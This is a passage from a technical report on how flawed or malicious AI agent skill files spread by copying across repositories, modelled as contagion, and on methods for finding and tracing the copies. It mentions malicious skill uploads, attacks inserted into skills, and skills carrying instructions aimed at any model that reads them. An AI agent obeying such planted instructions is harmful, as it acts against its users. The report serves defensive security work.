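The best available figure for *r* comes from He and colleagues, who found a median repair delay of 640 days in copied code. If owners repair copies at a constant rate, half remain unrepaired after 0.693/*r* days (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a median of 640 days gives an *r* of about 0.0011 a day. The number of unsafe copies holds steady when *c* equals *r*, which means each existing copy leads to a new one about every 920 days. For a flaw in 237 repositories, the number that referred to react-codeshift in January, one new copy about every four days would keep the total steady.

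When *c* is less than *r*, the number of unsafe copies falls, but slowly. If *c* is half of *r*, the number halves about every three and a half years. Even if nobody copies them again, halving takes 640 days.

These figures are optimistic because the median leaves out copies that nobody ever edited, which were 16.3% of the total. Suppose that share of copies is never repaired and the rest are repaired at the rate above. Any copying then makes the number of unsafe copies grow in the long run, because the ones never repaired accumulate. At one new copy per 920 days, the number would eventually double about every four years instead of holding steady.

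Nobody has published a value of *c* for skills, but we can estimate one roughly from the totals in Seddik's copy network. About 580,000 of the 2.19 million adoptions were exact copies of a text that another repository already had, or 0.26 copies per adoption. If adoptions arrived evenly over the ten months of data, the average one was about 150 days old at the end. Dividing copies per adoption by that age gives a *c* of about 0.0018 a day. Adoption was probably speeding up, which would make the average adoption younger and *c* higher.

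That is more than the repair rate for code, but the estimate is uncertain. Some of the 580,000 are updates to skills that repositories already had, and the period covers the first rush to adopt a popular new format. Risky skills may also spread less than others. Seddik flagged skills that bundle executable files, approve tools in advance or instruct the agent to do something risky, and these reached fewer repositories than they would if the flags were assigned at random (28.6% against 41.1%).

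The model also estimates how many files contain an instruction, not how much harm they can do. When Eriksen claimed the name react-codeshift and published an empty package under it, every copy of the command became harmless even though nobody had edited the files. The copies will stay harmless at least for as long as Eriksen keeps the name.

### Most copies lead nowhere

The rate *c* is an average, and hardly any copies are close to it. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that a few people pass to many others, and Seddik uses their solution, the negative binomial distribution.

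Let *m* be the average number of onward copies per adoption, and let *k* be the dispersion parameter, which is 0.086 for skills. As set out in *Group Testing under Superspreading Dynamics* (2021), the probability that one case leads to exactly *n* others is

P(*n*) = [Γ(*n* + *k*) / (Γ(*k*) *n*!)] *p*ⁿ (1 − *p*)ᵏ, with *p* = *m*/(*k* + *m*).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For *n* = 0 the bracket and *p*ⁿ both equal 1, which leaves

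P(0) = (1 − *p*)ᵏ = (1 + *m*/*k*)^(−*k*).

If each adoption of a skill leads to an assumed average of one onward copy, about 80% of adoptions produce no copies (P(0)), and the other 20% must produce an average of about five. Copying is distributed much more evenly in the growth model above, whose constant rates correspond to a *k* of 1. At the same mean, only half of all copies in that model would produce none.

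The mean of one is only an illustration, but the result does not depend on it much. The share of adoptions that produce no onward copy is 89% at a mean of 0.26, the rough figure from the totals, and still 70% at a mean of five.

For comparison, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated *k* at around 0.1 and suggested that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. Skill copying seems to be about as uneven.

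Uneven copying makes it harder for a flaw to get started. Suppose each copy leads to two others on average. If the copies were spread at random, a flaw that began in one repository would have about a 20% chance of dying out. With *k* at 0.086, the chance is about 90%, because others probably won't copy from any of the first few holders. A flaw that starts in ten unrelated repositories still has a 64% chance of taking off from at least one of them. Once it has taken off, unevenness does little to slow it. *Stochasticity and heterogeneity in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) describes outbreaks that, after one or two large spreading events, grow almost as fast as they would with even transmission.

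*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can occur even when each case leads to fewer than one other on average, so a low average is not much reassurance. An unsafe skill can spread this way if just one of the repositories holding it is a catalog that others copy from. A responder with a list of forty affected repositories will therefore learn more from checking whether other people copy from any of them than from the size of the list.

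### Which source people copy next

Seddik also modelled how people choose the repository they copy from. Each time somebody copied a batch of skills, the model compared the chosen source with the other repositories that already held those skills. The model, a conditional logit, scored each repository using the number of skills it held, how often people had copied from it before, its stars and its age. A repository's chance of being chosen was proportional to the exponential of its score.

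For batches of 10 to 99 files, the coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a repository with *N* past copies has a chance of being the next source proportional to *N*^1.64 when the other three properties are equal. A repository with twice as many past copies as another is therefore about three times as likely to be chosen, and one with ten times as many is about 44 times as likely. If a batch could have come from either a catalog with 200 past copies or one with 20, the larger catalog would be the source about 98% of the time.

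A coefficient of 1 would mean that sources attract new copies in proportion to their past copies, so a leading source would keep its relative lead without extending it. At 1.64, that lead grows. Individual skills attract new copies less than proportionally to their past copies. Both results held under all nine versions of the rule for recognising batch copies. How far an unsafe skill is likely to spread therefore depends more on which collection it is in than on how many people already have it.

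The figure of 44 is probably too high, because Seddik's method of inferring sources tends to attribute copies to large catalogs. The coefficient also doesn't show that past copying causes more copying. If a well-read blog recommends a catalog, people will keep copying it for months, and its past copies will predict its future ones without influencing them. The prediction is still useful for deciding where to look first, whatever the cause.

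### Reviewing 100 repositories

To test whether such predictions help, Seddik simulated a security review. Each method ranked repositories using only data from before 1 April 2026. Seddik then assumed that reviewers had removed every flagged skill from the top 100 repositories in each ranking, and counted how many later adoptions of high-risk skills this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

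Reviewing the 100 repositories with the highest source-choice scores would have prevented 14.9% of those adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. Reviewing a random 100 would also have prevented far fewer than using the model's scores. The order was the same when the split moved to 1 March or 1 May, and under a looser definition of high risk. A simulation of the spread also gave the same order, but this is weaker support because the simulation relies on the same model of how people choose sources.

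A responder may not need the model. In a related comparison, ranking repositories by how often others had copied from them identified 4.0 times as many later copies as ranking them by stars. Ranking by the number of skills held did about as well, and so did PageRank, which gives a repository more weight if the repositories that copy it are themselves copied. The thirtyfold difference between 14.9% and 0.5% therefore mostly reflects how poorly stars predict copying.

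The 14.9% is also a best case in some respects. The test assumes that reviewers remove everything flagged, but the flags mark what a skill can do, not whether it is harmful, so real reviewers would keep most of these skills. It also assumes that people who can't get a skill from a cleaned repository won't get it elsewhere, but many skills are available from several catalogs. Reviewing 100 repositories can also take a lot of reading, since a single catalog may hold thousands of skills. Still, 100 is about 0.04% of the repositories with skills, and no other published method comes close to achieving as much per repository reviewed.

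Reviewing the best 100 repositories, chosen with perfect hindsight, would have prevented only about a quarter of the later high-risk adoptions. About half of those adoptions involved skills that did not exist at the time of the split, so no review of existing files could have caught them. Much of the rest presumably came through many small sources outside any top 100. A one-off review can therefore prevent only a limited share of high-risk adoptions, and reviewers would need to repeat it as new skills appear.

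Seddik concludes that reviewers have weeks rather than hours to respond, because a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week. This applies to copying between repositories. Registries need to react much faster, because a malicious skill in a registry can harm the first person who installs it. Reviewers should also look beyond one agent's files, because a third of copies between agents' folders now cross from one agent to another. Someone who checks only the Claude Code folder could miss the same skill in the folder for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

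### Chains of copies or one large source

Estimating spread this way treats copying as a kind of contagion, a comparison with a long history. In their study of copied files, Jahanshahi and colleagues sorted the causes of copying into exposure (whether developers come across a file), infectiousness (what makes the file attractive) and susceptibility (how much a project needs it). These causes make a useful checklist that doesn't require choosing an equation, and it is easier to defend than a forecast that does.

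The most serious objection comes from research on social media. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion link postings on Twitter over a year. About 99% came either from the person who introduced the link or from somebody who got it directly from that person. Long chains were rare, and a link's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, had found much the same in seven online settings, including networked games.

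Chains and broadcasts can produce the same count but lead to very different future spread. In the Twitter data, the most and least chain-like events had growth curves of almost the same shape. The 237 repositories with react-codeshift could also have spread either way. The first appeared on 17 October, and Eriksen counted them 89 days later. If they had spread in a chain, with each copy leading to more, the number would have doubled about every 11 days and reached about 56,000 after another 89 days. If people had taken them all from the original, at fewer than three a day, the same period would have added another 237, or none if the author had corrected the original at the start of it.

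Most of the 237 were forks, so the second reading is probably closer to the truth. But the surviving copies on registry pages show that some copies were themselves copied. A responder should therefore trace the origin of at least a sample of the copies before extrapolating a growth curve. In the model, copies taken from the source count toward *s*, which a correction stops, and only copies of copies count toward *c*.

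Skills seem to fall between the two patterns. The most widely copied skill that Seddik describes passed through as many as 12 generations of copying, far more than a single broadcast would produce. But only a quarter of the adoptions that the simulated review prevented were indirect copies.

A second objection concerns the threshold. In the growth model a flaw spreads only if *c*/*r* is above 1. On a random network where some members have many more contacts than others, the threshold is lower:

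1 / (1 + (σ/*d*)²),

where *d* is the average number of contacts and σ is the standard deviation. If σ is three times *d*, the threshold is 0.1. It approaches zero on very large networks with enormous hubs, since even a weakly spreading item will soon reach a hub. Goel and colleagues call the idea of a tipping point "largely irrelevant" to the events they studied. Catalogs are hubs of this kind, because they copy from many repositories and many repositories copy from them. A ratio below 1 is thus no guarantee that a flaw will die out soon, although one above 1 is still a bad sign.

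Contagion models can take hubs into account. When Goel and colleagues simulated a weakly infectious item on a network with hubs, the results matched many features of the Twitter data, though not the full variety of shapes. Security forecasts are often simpler. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how infections spread among agents by assuming a homogeneous network and a baseline clearance rate of 5% of infections per cycle, but the measured copying of skills is less even than this.

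Other models use numbers that nobody has measured. Cai, Xiong and Lian (2025), in *Research on network security vulnerability risk contagion in software supply chain*, simulated how risk passes between attackers, software suppliers and users. In their simulation, targeted attacks spread risk faster than random ones, which is believable. But several quantities were hard to measure, so they set some values from expert opinion and convenience and others from case reports. A responder can use such a model to see what follows from its assumptions, but not to estimate how many copies to expect.

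### Comparing skills with copied code

The repair rate in the growth model comes from code, so using it here assumes that people treat copied skills similarly. The 20.9% follow rate for skills is much lower than the 47% to 84% of vulnerable code files that projects repaired, but the two aren't directly comparable because the skills figure isn't limited to security fixes and covers a much shorter period.

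In the growth model, at the code repair rate of 0.0011 a day, owners would have repaired about 15% of copies after 150 days and 28% after 300. The 20.9% for skills lies between those figures, so it isn't evidence that people neglect skills more than code, or that they will catch up. If some owners follow their sources within days and the rest never do, the share could stay near 20.9% indefinitely.

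The follow rate was published without a waiting time, so converting it into a daily rate requires guessing one. The table uses guesses of 100 and 300 days.

| Basis for the repair rate | *r* per day | Copying that keeps the number steady |
|---|---|---|
| Code, median delay of 640 days | 0.0011 | One new copy per unsafe copy every 920 days |
| Code, mean delay of 769 days | 0.0013 | Every 770 days |
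| Skills, if 20.9% had followed after 100 days | 0.0023 | Every 430 days |
| Skills, if 20.9% had followed after 300 days | 0.0008 | Every 1,280 days |

The two rows for code differ because repairs do not happen at a constant rate. If they did, and the median were 640 days, the mean would be about 920 days, not 769.

The 920-day figure therefore shouldn't be taken literally for skills. But in every row of the table, an unsafe copy can replace itself even if people copy it less than once a year, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy with code. The rough estimate of *c* for skills, one new copy about every 570 days, falls within the table's range, so we can't tell from the available figures whether the average flawed skill is gaining or losing copies.

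In both cases, correcting the source also leaves most copies unsafe for months. Nobody has measured how often skill owners apply security fixes in particular, so the evidence does not show that they are worse at applying them than other developers.

Jahanshahi and colleagues found that a file from a popular project is more likely to be copied than one from an obscure project, yet at least half of all copied files originated in small and medium-sized projects. Popularity seems to be a slightly better guide for code than for skills, where stars predict almost nothing, but a responder could not safely check only the well-known repositories in either case. Jahanshahi and colleagues also found that the tendency to copy a given file has declined over the years. If the copying of skills also declines once the format is no longer new, values of *c* from the first ten months will overstate later spread.

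## Finding the copies

The 237 repositories with the react-codeshift command were easy to find because they all contained the same unusual name. Many unsafe instructions contain nothing so distinctive, so the responder has to look for files that resemble the flawed one. Methods that need little computation find exact and lightly edited copies. Methods that need more also find rewritten copies, but they return many skills that merely cover the same subject. A similar file may no longer have the flaw, or may never have had it, so each candidate needs a second check.

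### Four types of clone

Researchers who study copied code usually distinguish four types of clone. *VUDDY* (Kim, Woo et al., 2017) defines them by how much the code has changed, and *SkillClone* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) adapts them to skills.

| Type | Change in code | Change in a skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, exact | None | Almost none in the header, prose or code | A catalog imports the folder as it is |
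| 2, renamed | New names, comments or spacing | Cosmetic changes to the header or code | Somebody replaces npx with bunx |
| 3, edited | Statements added, removed or moved | Changes to some parts, with the main workflow intact | Somebody deletes one section and adds their own steps |
| 4, rewritten | Different code that does the same thing | Different text that gives the agent the same ability | A language model rewords the whole skill |

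The types describe how similar skills are, not where they came from. A responder looking for a flaw still needs to find every similar skill, because any of them may contain it.

People who copy a skill often change it in several ways at once. Wu and colleagues sorted such changes into 46 patterns, and a search method has to handle all of them.

### Hashes and word sequences

The easiest method is to look up content hashes. The source repository's history contains every earlier version of the skill, so a responder can hash each unsafe version and search for that hash in a collection of known files. This works very well on mirrors. Zhu and colleagues found that 234 of the 236 skills in the repository clawdbot/skills were byte-for-byte the same as those in openclaw/skills.

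Any edit changes the hash, so it helps to hash the body of a skill separately from its header. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled a library of 216,938 skills and found a PowerPoint skill with exactly the same body in 41 repositories. A hash of the body would find all 41 even if some owners had changed the header. It also helps to hash each script separately, because people may rewrite the instructions and keep the code.

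MinHash can detect copies despite small edits. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words, and estimates what share of all the distinct sequences in two texts appear in both. It applies many hash functions to each text's sequences and keeps only the smallest value from each function. Sha and colleagues used 128 functions. The share of the 128 values that match between two texts estimates their similarity, so a program can compare two short lists of numbers instead of two files.

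The estimate depends heavily on how the edits are distributed. A text of 500 words has 496 five-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them and leaves the similarity at 0.98. Replacing every tenth word changes about 250 and lowers the similarity to 0.33, even though nine-tenths of the words are the same. At the 0.8 threshold that Sha and colleagues used, MinHash would find the first copy and miss the second.

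In one library of agent skills, 4.5% of skills had exactly the same text as another skill after minor clean-up, and 11.5% had a near-duplicate according to MinHash. Both figures are low because a program generated more than half of the library from papers and documentation, and those skills have almost no duplicates. Among the 102,373 skills collected from GitHub and ClawHub, about 10% had an exact copy and about 24% had a near-duplicate. Exact matching would therefore miss more than half of the skills that have a near-duplicate.

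### Word weights and embeddings

TF-IDF, a standard method in text search, counts how often each word occurs in a file, regardless of order, and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The similarity of two files is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. A copy with rearranged or partly reworded sentences will still score high if it keeps the unusual words.

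TF-IDF produces more false matches than MinHash because skills on the same subject share unusual words. Two people who independently write skills for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, will both mention its command `kubectl`. TF-IDF also does badly on translations, which may share only the commands with the original.

Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text, so they should in principle match texts despite synonyms or translation. Sha and colleagues tried seven embedding models with the same similarity threshold of 0.9. The models flagged between 49% and 93% of the library as having a near-duplicate. When the researchers read some of the high-scoring pairs, they found different skills on related topics.

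Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, had more success, partly because they based their threshold on the scores of unrelated skills. Their method, developed at Palo Alto Networks, computes separate embeddings for a skill's instructions, code and tool declarations and reduces each to 320 bits. The fingerprint is at most 120 bytes, compared with about 8,400 for a TF-IDF list. In a test on 50 rewritten skills, the method recognised all 50 in one run and 49 in another. TF-IDF recognised 45, with a threshold chosen afterwards to suit it. In the five it missed, a model had rewritten both the instructions and the code.

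The test was small, with five original skills and only ten unrelated pairs for the fingerprint. Its translations were between programming languages, so it gives little evidence of whether the method would recognise the Japanese version of react-modernization. In a larger check for false matches, the method flagged 11 of 125,678 pairs of real skills with different names, and all 11 were genuine reuse.

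### How SkillReuse scores a pair

Zhu and colleagues have since renamed their detector SkillReuse. It builds on TF-IDF but compares the parts of a skill separately. Their main example is a skill, written by a developer called zebbern, that tests whether a website's users can open other people's records by changing an ID in a request. The skill contained 26 blocks of code. A second developer moved the code into 24 other files and replaced it with links, but kept the header almost unchanged, including the line naming zebbern as the author.

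SkillReuse first splits each SKILL.md into its header, prose and code. It computes TF-IDF weights for each part and compresses them to 256 numbers, so that words which tend to occur together count as related. It then calculates a cosine similarity for each part. For this pair the results are

header *h* = 0.95, prose *p* = 0.60, code *c* = 0.

The code similarity is 0 because the second file has no code left to compare. A simple average of the three similarities would be 0.52. For two unrelated Kubernetes skills with similarities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.40, the average would be 0.47, so averaging hardly distinguishes a copy from an unrelated skill.

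The detector therefore also multiplies the similarities together in pairs. These interaction terms are high only if both parts match well:

*hp* = 0.57, *pc* = 0, *hc* = 0.

For the Kubernetes skills, *hp* is only 0.25. SkillReuse also measures the ordinary TF-IDF similarity of the whole files, which is 0.61 for the security-testing pair. It also compares the documents' structure, such as their length and number of code blocks, and this similarity is 0.38 for the same pair.

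A logistic model combines the eight numbers. It multiplies each by a weight learned from labelled pairs, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The security-testing pair scores 0.82, which corresponds to a *z* of about 1.5. The Kubernetes pair scores 0.31. At a threshold of 0.50, SkillReuse classifies only the security-testing pair as a clone.

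The score of 0.82 is not the probability that the pair is a clone, because half of the pairs used to train the model were clones, whereas almost all pairs in a large collection are unrelated. If one pair in a thousand were a clone and the training pairs were otherwise typical, a score of 0.82 would mean a chance of less than half a percent. The real chance is probably higher, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included difficult unrelated pairs in the training data. Still, this example is convincing because of the surviving author line, not the score.

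A last set of rules assigns the type. If every part present in both skills has a similarity of at least 0.90, the pair is an exact clone. Otherwise, if the similarities are all within 0.20 of each other, it is a renamed one. If the prose similarity is at least 0.50 but the code is missing or scores lower than that, the pair counts as rewritten, and anything else counts as edited. The separate similarities are more useful to a responder than the label, which can misdescribe what changed. The rules label the security-testing pair as rewritten, although the second developer had mostly just moved the code. They would also label a pair with similarities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 as renamed, even though every part had changed a great deal.

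The overall score that Liu and colleagues use assigns a similarity of 0 to any part, such as code, that only one of the two skills has. If their program read only the two SKILL.md files, this pair could score at most 0.46, even with identical instructions. To reach their threshold of 0.85, the program would also need to read the 24 new files.

SkillReuse has a similar weakness with translations. To save time on large collections, its first version discarded any pair with a prose similarity below 0.10 before comparing the code. This filter could discard a Japanese translation with exactly the same commands as the English original.

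### Results on 300 labelled pairs

Zhu and colleagues tested SkillReuse on 150 pairs of clones and 150 unrelated pairs. Half of the clone pairs came from GitHub forks. The researchers made the other half by altering skills, for example by removing the code or having a language model reword everything. Of the unrelated pairs, 100 were from the same category, such as two Kubernetes skills.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were clones, and recall is the share of clone pairs that a method flagged. F1 is a kind of average of the two that is high only when both are high.

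| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 0.962 | 0.673 | 0.792 | 19% |
| TF-IDF on the whole file | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 67% |
| Code only | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.732 | 40% |
| Prose only | 0.814 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 60% |
| SkillReuse | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 81% |

MinHash and TF-IDF each caught at least 94% of the clones in each of the other three types, so a responder looking for lightly edited copies gains little from a more complicated method. SkillReuse found nine more clones than TF-IDF and raised eight fewer false alarms. All 11 clones it missed were rewritten ones.

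The F1 of 0.939 is probably too high. The researchers set the weights and threshold using the same 300 pairs, and when they trained the model on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average F1 was 0.920. They also chose the difficult unrelated pairs only from those with similarity scores between 0.15 and 0.45, which excluded the unrelated pairs most likely to fool this kind of detector. SkillReuse did worse on a later benchmark of 450 pairs.

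It is also unclear how much the interaction terms help. In the first version, F1 fell by 6.1 points when the researchers removed everything based on the separate parts, but they did not remove the interaction terms alone. Removing the comparison of document shape lowered F1 by 4.9 points, so a fair amount of the benefit comes from things like counting code blocks.

### Clones among 137,470 skills

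In the current version of the study, Zhu and colleagues ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills. It found a clone for 66.8% of them, but only 14.6% were exact duplicates. A search by hash alone would miss most of the clones SkillReuse found.

The 66.8% depends on a threshold of 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 raises the share to 89.0%, which adds about 30,500 skills. The added skills no doubt include both heavily rewritten copies and skills that only share a subject, but the data don't show how many of each.

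Even a very accurate detector would produce many false links because the collection contains about 9.4 billion possible pairs. If SkillReuse wrongly linked one in 100,000 unrelated pairs, it would produce around 94,000 false links, enough to give most skills at least one false clone if the links were spread evenly. A benchmark with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to detect such a low error rate.

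Following links from one skill to the next makes the problem worse, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C when A and C have almost nothing in common. Such chains put 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, into a single cluster, which is too many to treat as copies of one original. The first version of the study, which covered 20,000 skills, counted a cluster of 9,016 as a single "skill concept". This is largely why it concluded that the number of skills was inflated 3.5 times. Without that cluster, the ratio would be below two.

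The first version also concluded that most people modify the skills they copy, because 96% of the pairs within groups of same-named clones differed. Counting pairs exaggerates how common modification is. If 20 copies in a family of 40 are identical and the other 20 are each different, 76% of the pairs differ. Gao and colleagues counted copies instead and found that modification at adoption was "not prevalent". Hash searches may therefore be more useful than one would expect from the 96% figure.

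A shared name is poor evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues found two skills called prompt-optimizer that worked quite differently and seemed to have been written independently. The skills called "pdf" in the first SkillReuse study ranged from 541 to 56,613 characters.

The best threshold depends on how the results will be used. A low threshold makes sense if a program will check each candidate for the flaw, because a false match does little harm. Anyone who plans to write to the owner of every match needs a much higher one.

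### Related skills without the flaw

Zhu and colleagues also examined whether security-relevant text survives in clones. They started from 938 skills containing text such as attack commands or hard-coded passwords. SkillReuse connected these seed skills to 6,376 others through 16,587 links, but the related skill contained the same security-relevant pattern as the seed in only 2,676 (16%) of those links.

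The 16% is a share of links, and one skill can have links to several seeds. At most 2,676 of the 6,376 related skills (42%) contained a pattern from a seed, and probably fewer did. The first version of the study, with 141 seeds, found the pattern in 29% of clones and attributed its absence from the rest to people changing or removing it when they adapted the skill. But some of the skills may never have contained it, since SkillReuse links skills by resemblance. The check could also have missed reworded patterns.

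One seed in the first version was a collection of commands for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It had 30 clones by 22 authors. The paper warns that a registry that removed the original would miss 30 clones with the same attack code, but by the paper's own count only nine still had that code. The code may also be harmless in a penetration-testing skill.

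Similarity was even less useful for the ClawHavoc campaign of malicious uploads, where only three links kept the payload. The attackers had disguised their skills as many different tools, so the surrounding text did little to show that they were related. Searching for the payload itself, or for other uploads by the same accounts, works better, since two accounts had published most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected.

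Liu and colleagues found similar results. They examined 360 skills into which two programs had inserted attacks, and their fingerprint matched 335 (93%) to a benign skill. But only three of 44 malicious skills found in the wild resembled a benign one. When the researchers used resemblance to known malicious skills as a test for malice, the best F1 was 0.735, and the test wrongly flagged 32% of benign skills. A method that checked what skills do had an F1 of 0.946.

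A high similarity score doesn't show that a particular part of a skill is safe. Of 262 inserted attacks that Liu and colleagues could compare with a clean original, 252 had changed the instructions, and all 252 altered texts still scored above the threshold for a match. The researchers therefore recommend using similarity only to decide which known skill to compare a new one with, and exact hashes to determine which parts have changed.

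### Matching the vulnerable lines

Researchers have long been able to find unfixed copies of code more directly, by searching for the lines that a security fix changed. *ReDeBug* (Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, 2012) uses the patch to decide which lines to search for. Suppose a program copies a user's input into an eight-character space without checking the input's length. If the patch replaces the copying command with a safer one, ReDeBug searches for the old command and the lines around it. If the patch only adds a length check before the command, it deletes no lines, so ReDeBug searches for the surrounding lines alone.

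After removing comments and differences in spacing and capitals, it divides the vulnerable snippet into overlapping groups of four lines. If *A* is the set of these groups and *B* is the set from another file, the containment of the snippet in the file is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|.

ReDeBug reports a match only if this ratio is 1, meaning that the file contains every group. If somebody has added the missing length check, the groups that span the new line no longer match, and ReDeBug correctly ignores the file. Dividing by |*A*| also means that the length of the file doesn't matter. A seven-line snippet has four groups, and a 1,000-line file has 997. Even if the file contained the whole snippet, the similarity that MinHash estimates would be about 0.004.

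Jang and colleagues checked 376 security patches against 2.1 billion lines of code in less than eight minutes and found 15,546 unpatched copies. They reported 1,532 of these to the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, who had confirmed 145 as real bugs by publication. The true number may be higher, since some reports may still have been awaiting a reply. But some matches were in code that the finished program never included. Of 1,354 matches the researchers checked, 831 (61%) were in code that the program used.

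ReDeBug misses a copy if somebody has renamed a variable in the lines it searches for. VUDDY, the detector by Kim and colleagues, handles this by replacing the names of variables, data types and called functions with placeholders, then hashing each whole function. It found 133,812 vulnerable functions in 25,253 projects. The researchers deliberately left out edited and rewritten copies, because a single added check often fixes a vulnerability and a looser search would report the fixed code as vulnerable. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that developers fixed just by reordering statements.

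Later detectors allow for more changes by also looking for the patch. According to *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024), MVP reports a function only if it matches the vulnerable version and not the patched one. *MOVERY* (2022) finds copies that have changed in other ways by keeping only the essential lines of the flaw and the patch, and by also using the oldest vulnerable version of the function. *VulCoCo* (2025) uses a language model to check whether each candidate still contains the vulnerability.

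### Applying the same test to instructions

This approach works well for skills when the flaw is a specific piece of text. In react-modernization, the flawed text is `react-codeshift` and the corrected text is `jscodeshift`, so a program can search each candidate for both.

| Flawed text | Corrected text | Likely status of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Unfixed |
| Absent | Present | Fixed |
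| Present | Present | Partly fixed, or warns against the flawed command |
| Absent | Absent | Reworded, missing that section, or never flawed |

Someone has to read the copies in the last two rows, because a skill can contain the flawed text and still be safe. One example is a skill that tells the agent never to run `npx react-codeshift`.

Replacing names with placeholders, as VUDDY does, would be a mistake here because the flawed and corrected commands differ only in the package name and would become identical. Ignoring spacing and capitals, however, is as harmless in prose as in most code.

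Fixes that only add a safeguard are harder to check. For example, an author might fix a skill that deletes old files by adding an instruction to ask the user first. In code, ReDeBug can look for the gap where the new line belongs. In a skill, the safeguard could be anywhere in the file, or in the project's AGENTS.md, and still affect what the agent does. A deletion command without a safeguard next to it is therefore only a candidate for review.

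The hardest flaws to find are those that people can word in many ways, such as advice to switch off certificate checks. For these, the responder has to describe the dangerous behavior and have a language model judge whether each candidate contains instructions to do it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) takes a similar approach to code, extracting the conditions behind known vulnerabilities from past fixes and using them to search code that may look quite different. The model that reads the candidates should have no tools or credentials, because a malicious skill may contain instructions aimed at any model that reads it.

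These detectors were built for code, and their accuracy on prose could be much lower. Even in code, finding the same flaw in a different setting is difficult. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) tested ReDeBug and a newer tool, FIRE, on vulnerabilities that developers had fixed in one place and later fixed in another. Both tools struggled, possibly because the code in the two places differed too much. Prose usually varies more than code, so a responder will probably miss some reworded copies.

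### A search procedure and when to stop

*Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) deals with the trade-off by running two detectors with loose settings, combining their results, and then checking each candidate separately. The same order suits a search for copied skills:

1. Write down the flawed text, the corrected text, and anything in the flaw that people are unlikely to change, such as a package name, a web address or the hash of a bundled script.
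2. Look up the hash of every unsafe version, then search for each unusual piece of text on its own. Include every agent's folders, since Seddik found that people often copy skills between agents without adapting them. Include other spellings of the file name too, because 1.4% of the files that Destefanis and colleagues collected had names such as skill.md.
3. Check the places that GitHub's code search leaves out, especially forks and branches other than the default one. Check the registries as well, and start with any catalog that contains the skill.
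4. Run MinHash and TF-IDF on a downloaded collection of skills, with low thresholds. Compare the code separately from the prose, so that translated copies with the original commands are not lost.
5. Test every candidate for the flawed and corrected text, and read those that the test doesn't settle.
6. Search again from step 2, using each confirmed unsafe copy that differs from the original. Don't use copies that merely look related, because that is how a search ends up with a cluster of 61,651 skills.

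If the skill is malicious, the accounts that published it and the addresses it contacts are further things to search for in step 2.

The responder can stop searching once a complete round finds no new unsafe copies and a random sample of the remaining candidates, which scored too low for anyone to check, contains none either. If a sample of *n* candidates contains no unsafe copies, the responder can be 95% confident that unsafe copies make up less than about 3/*n* of all the remaining candidates.

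If 5,000 candidates remain and a sample of 300 is clean, up to 1% of the candidates, or 50 skills, could still be unsafe. With a clean sample of 1,500, the limit is about ten. Fifty unsafe copies may be acceptable if the command causes an error, but probably not if it gives away passwords. If the sample does contain an unsafe copy, the responder should lower the threshold for checking and do another round. The limit applies only to the candidates on the list, not to private repositories or public ones that the search never reached.

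## Recording and recovering where a copy came from

A responder who has found the unsafe copies still needs to know the source and version of each one, to find out who can correct the text and whether the copy predates the correction. Some tools now record both when they install a skill. Most copies have no such record, so the responder has to work out the origin from the file and its history.

### What a useful record contains

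A useful record includes the source's address, the exact version copied, a hash of the files, and any local changes. *Lock files*, from the documentation for the skill installer AgentSkills CLI, gives example entries for web-design-guidelines, the skill that reached 972 repositories in Seddik's study. The installer lists installed skills in two lock files, a global one that stays on the user's machine and a project one that belongs in the repository with the code.

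| Information | Example | Question it answers | Lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `vercel-labs/agent-skills` on GitHub | Who can correct the original? | Both |
| Path | `skills/web-design-guidelines/SKILL.md` | Which skill in that repository is it? | Both |
| Branch or tag | Absent unless the user specifies one | Which named version did the user ask for? | Both |
| Git's hash of the source folder | `3116f3e6…` | Which version did the installer copy, and has the source changed since? | Global |
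| Hash of the installed files | `f3bc47f8…` | Has anybody edited the copy? | Project |
| Date | 23 May 2026 | Did the installation come before or after a fix? | Global |
| Local changes | No field | What would an update overwrite? | Neither |

The example doesn't include a commit, but a responder can identify the version from the folder's Git hash. Git computes this hash from the folder's contents, so the responder can go back through the source's history until the folder has the same hash. Several commits in a row may match if they changed only other folders, but the skill is identical in all of them.

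A responder can see the global file only if the user shares it, but the project file is visible in any public repository that includes it. The project file has no date, but the repository's history shows when the entry appeared, and the responder can compute the installer's own hash for each version of the source to see which one matches. Searching public lock files for `wshobson/agents` would also give a partial list of the projects that installed skills from there, which ordinary copying never provides.

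Each entry records only one copying step. If a developer installed a skill from a catalog, the entry identifies the catalog but not where the catalog got the skill. That earlier source can be traced only if the catalog's owner also kept a record.

### How often people record a source

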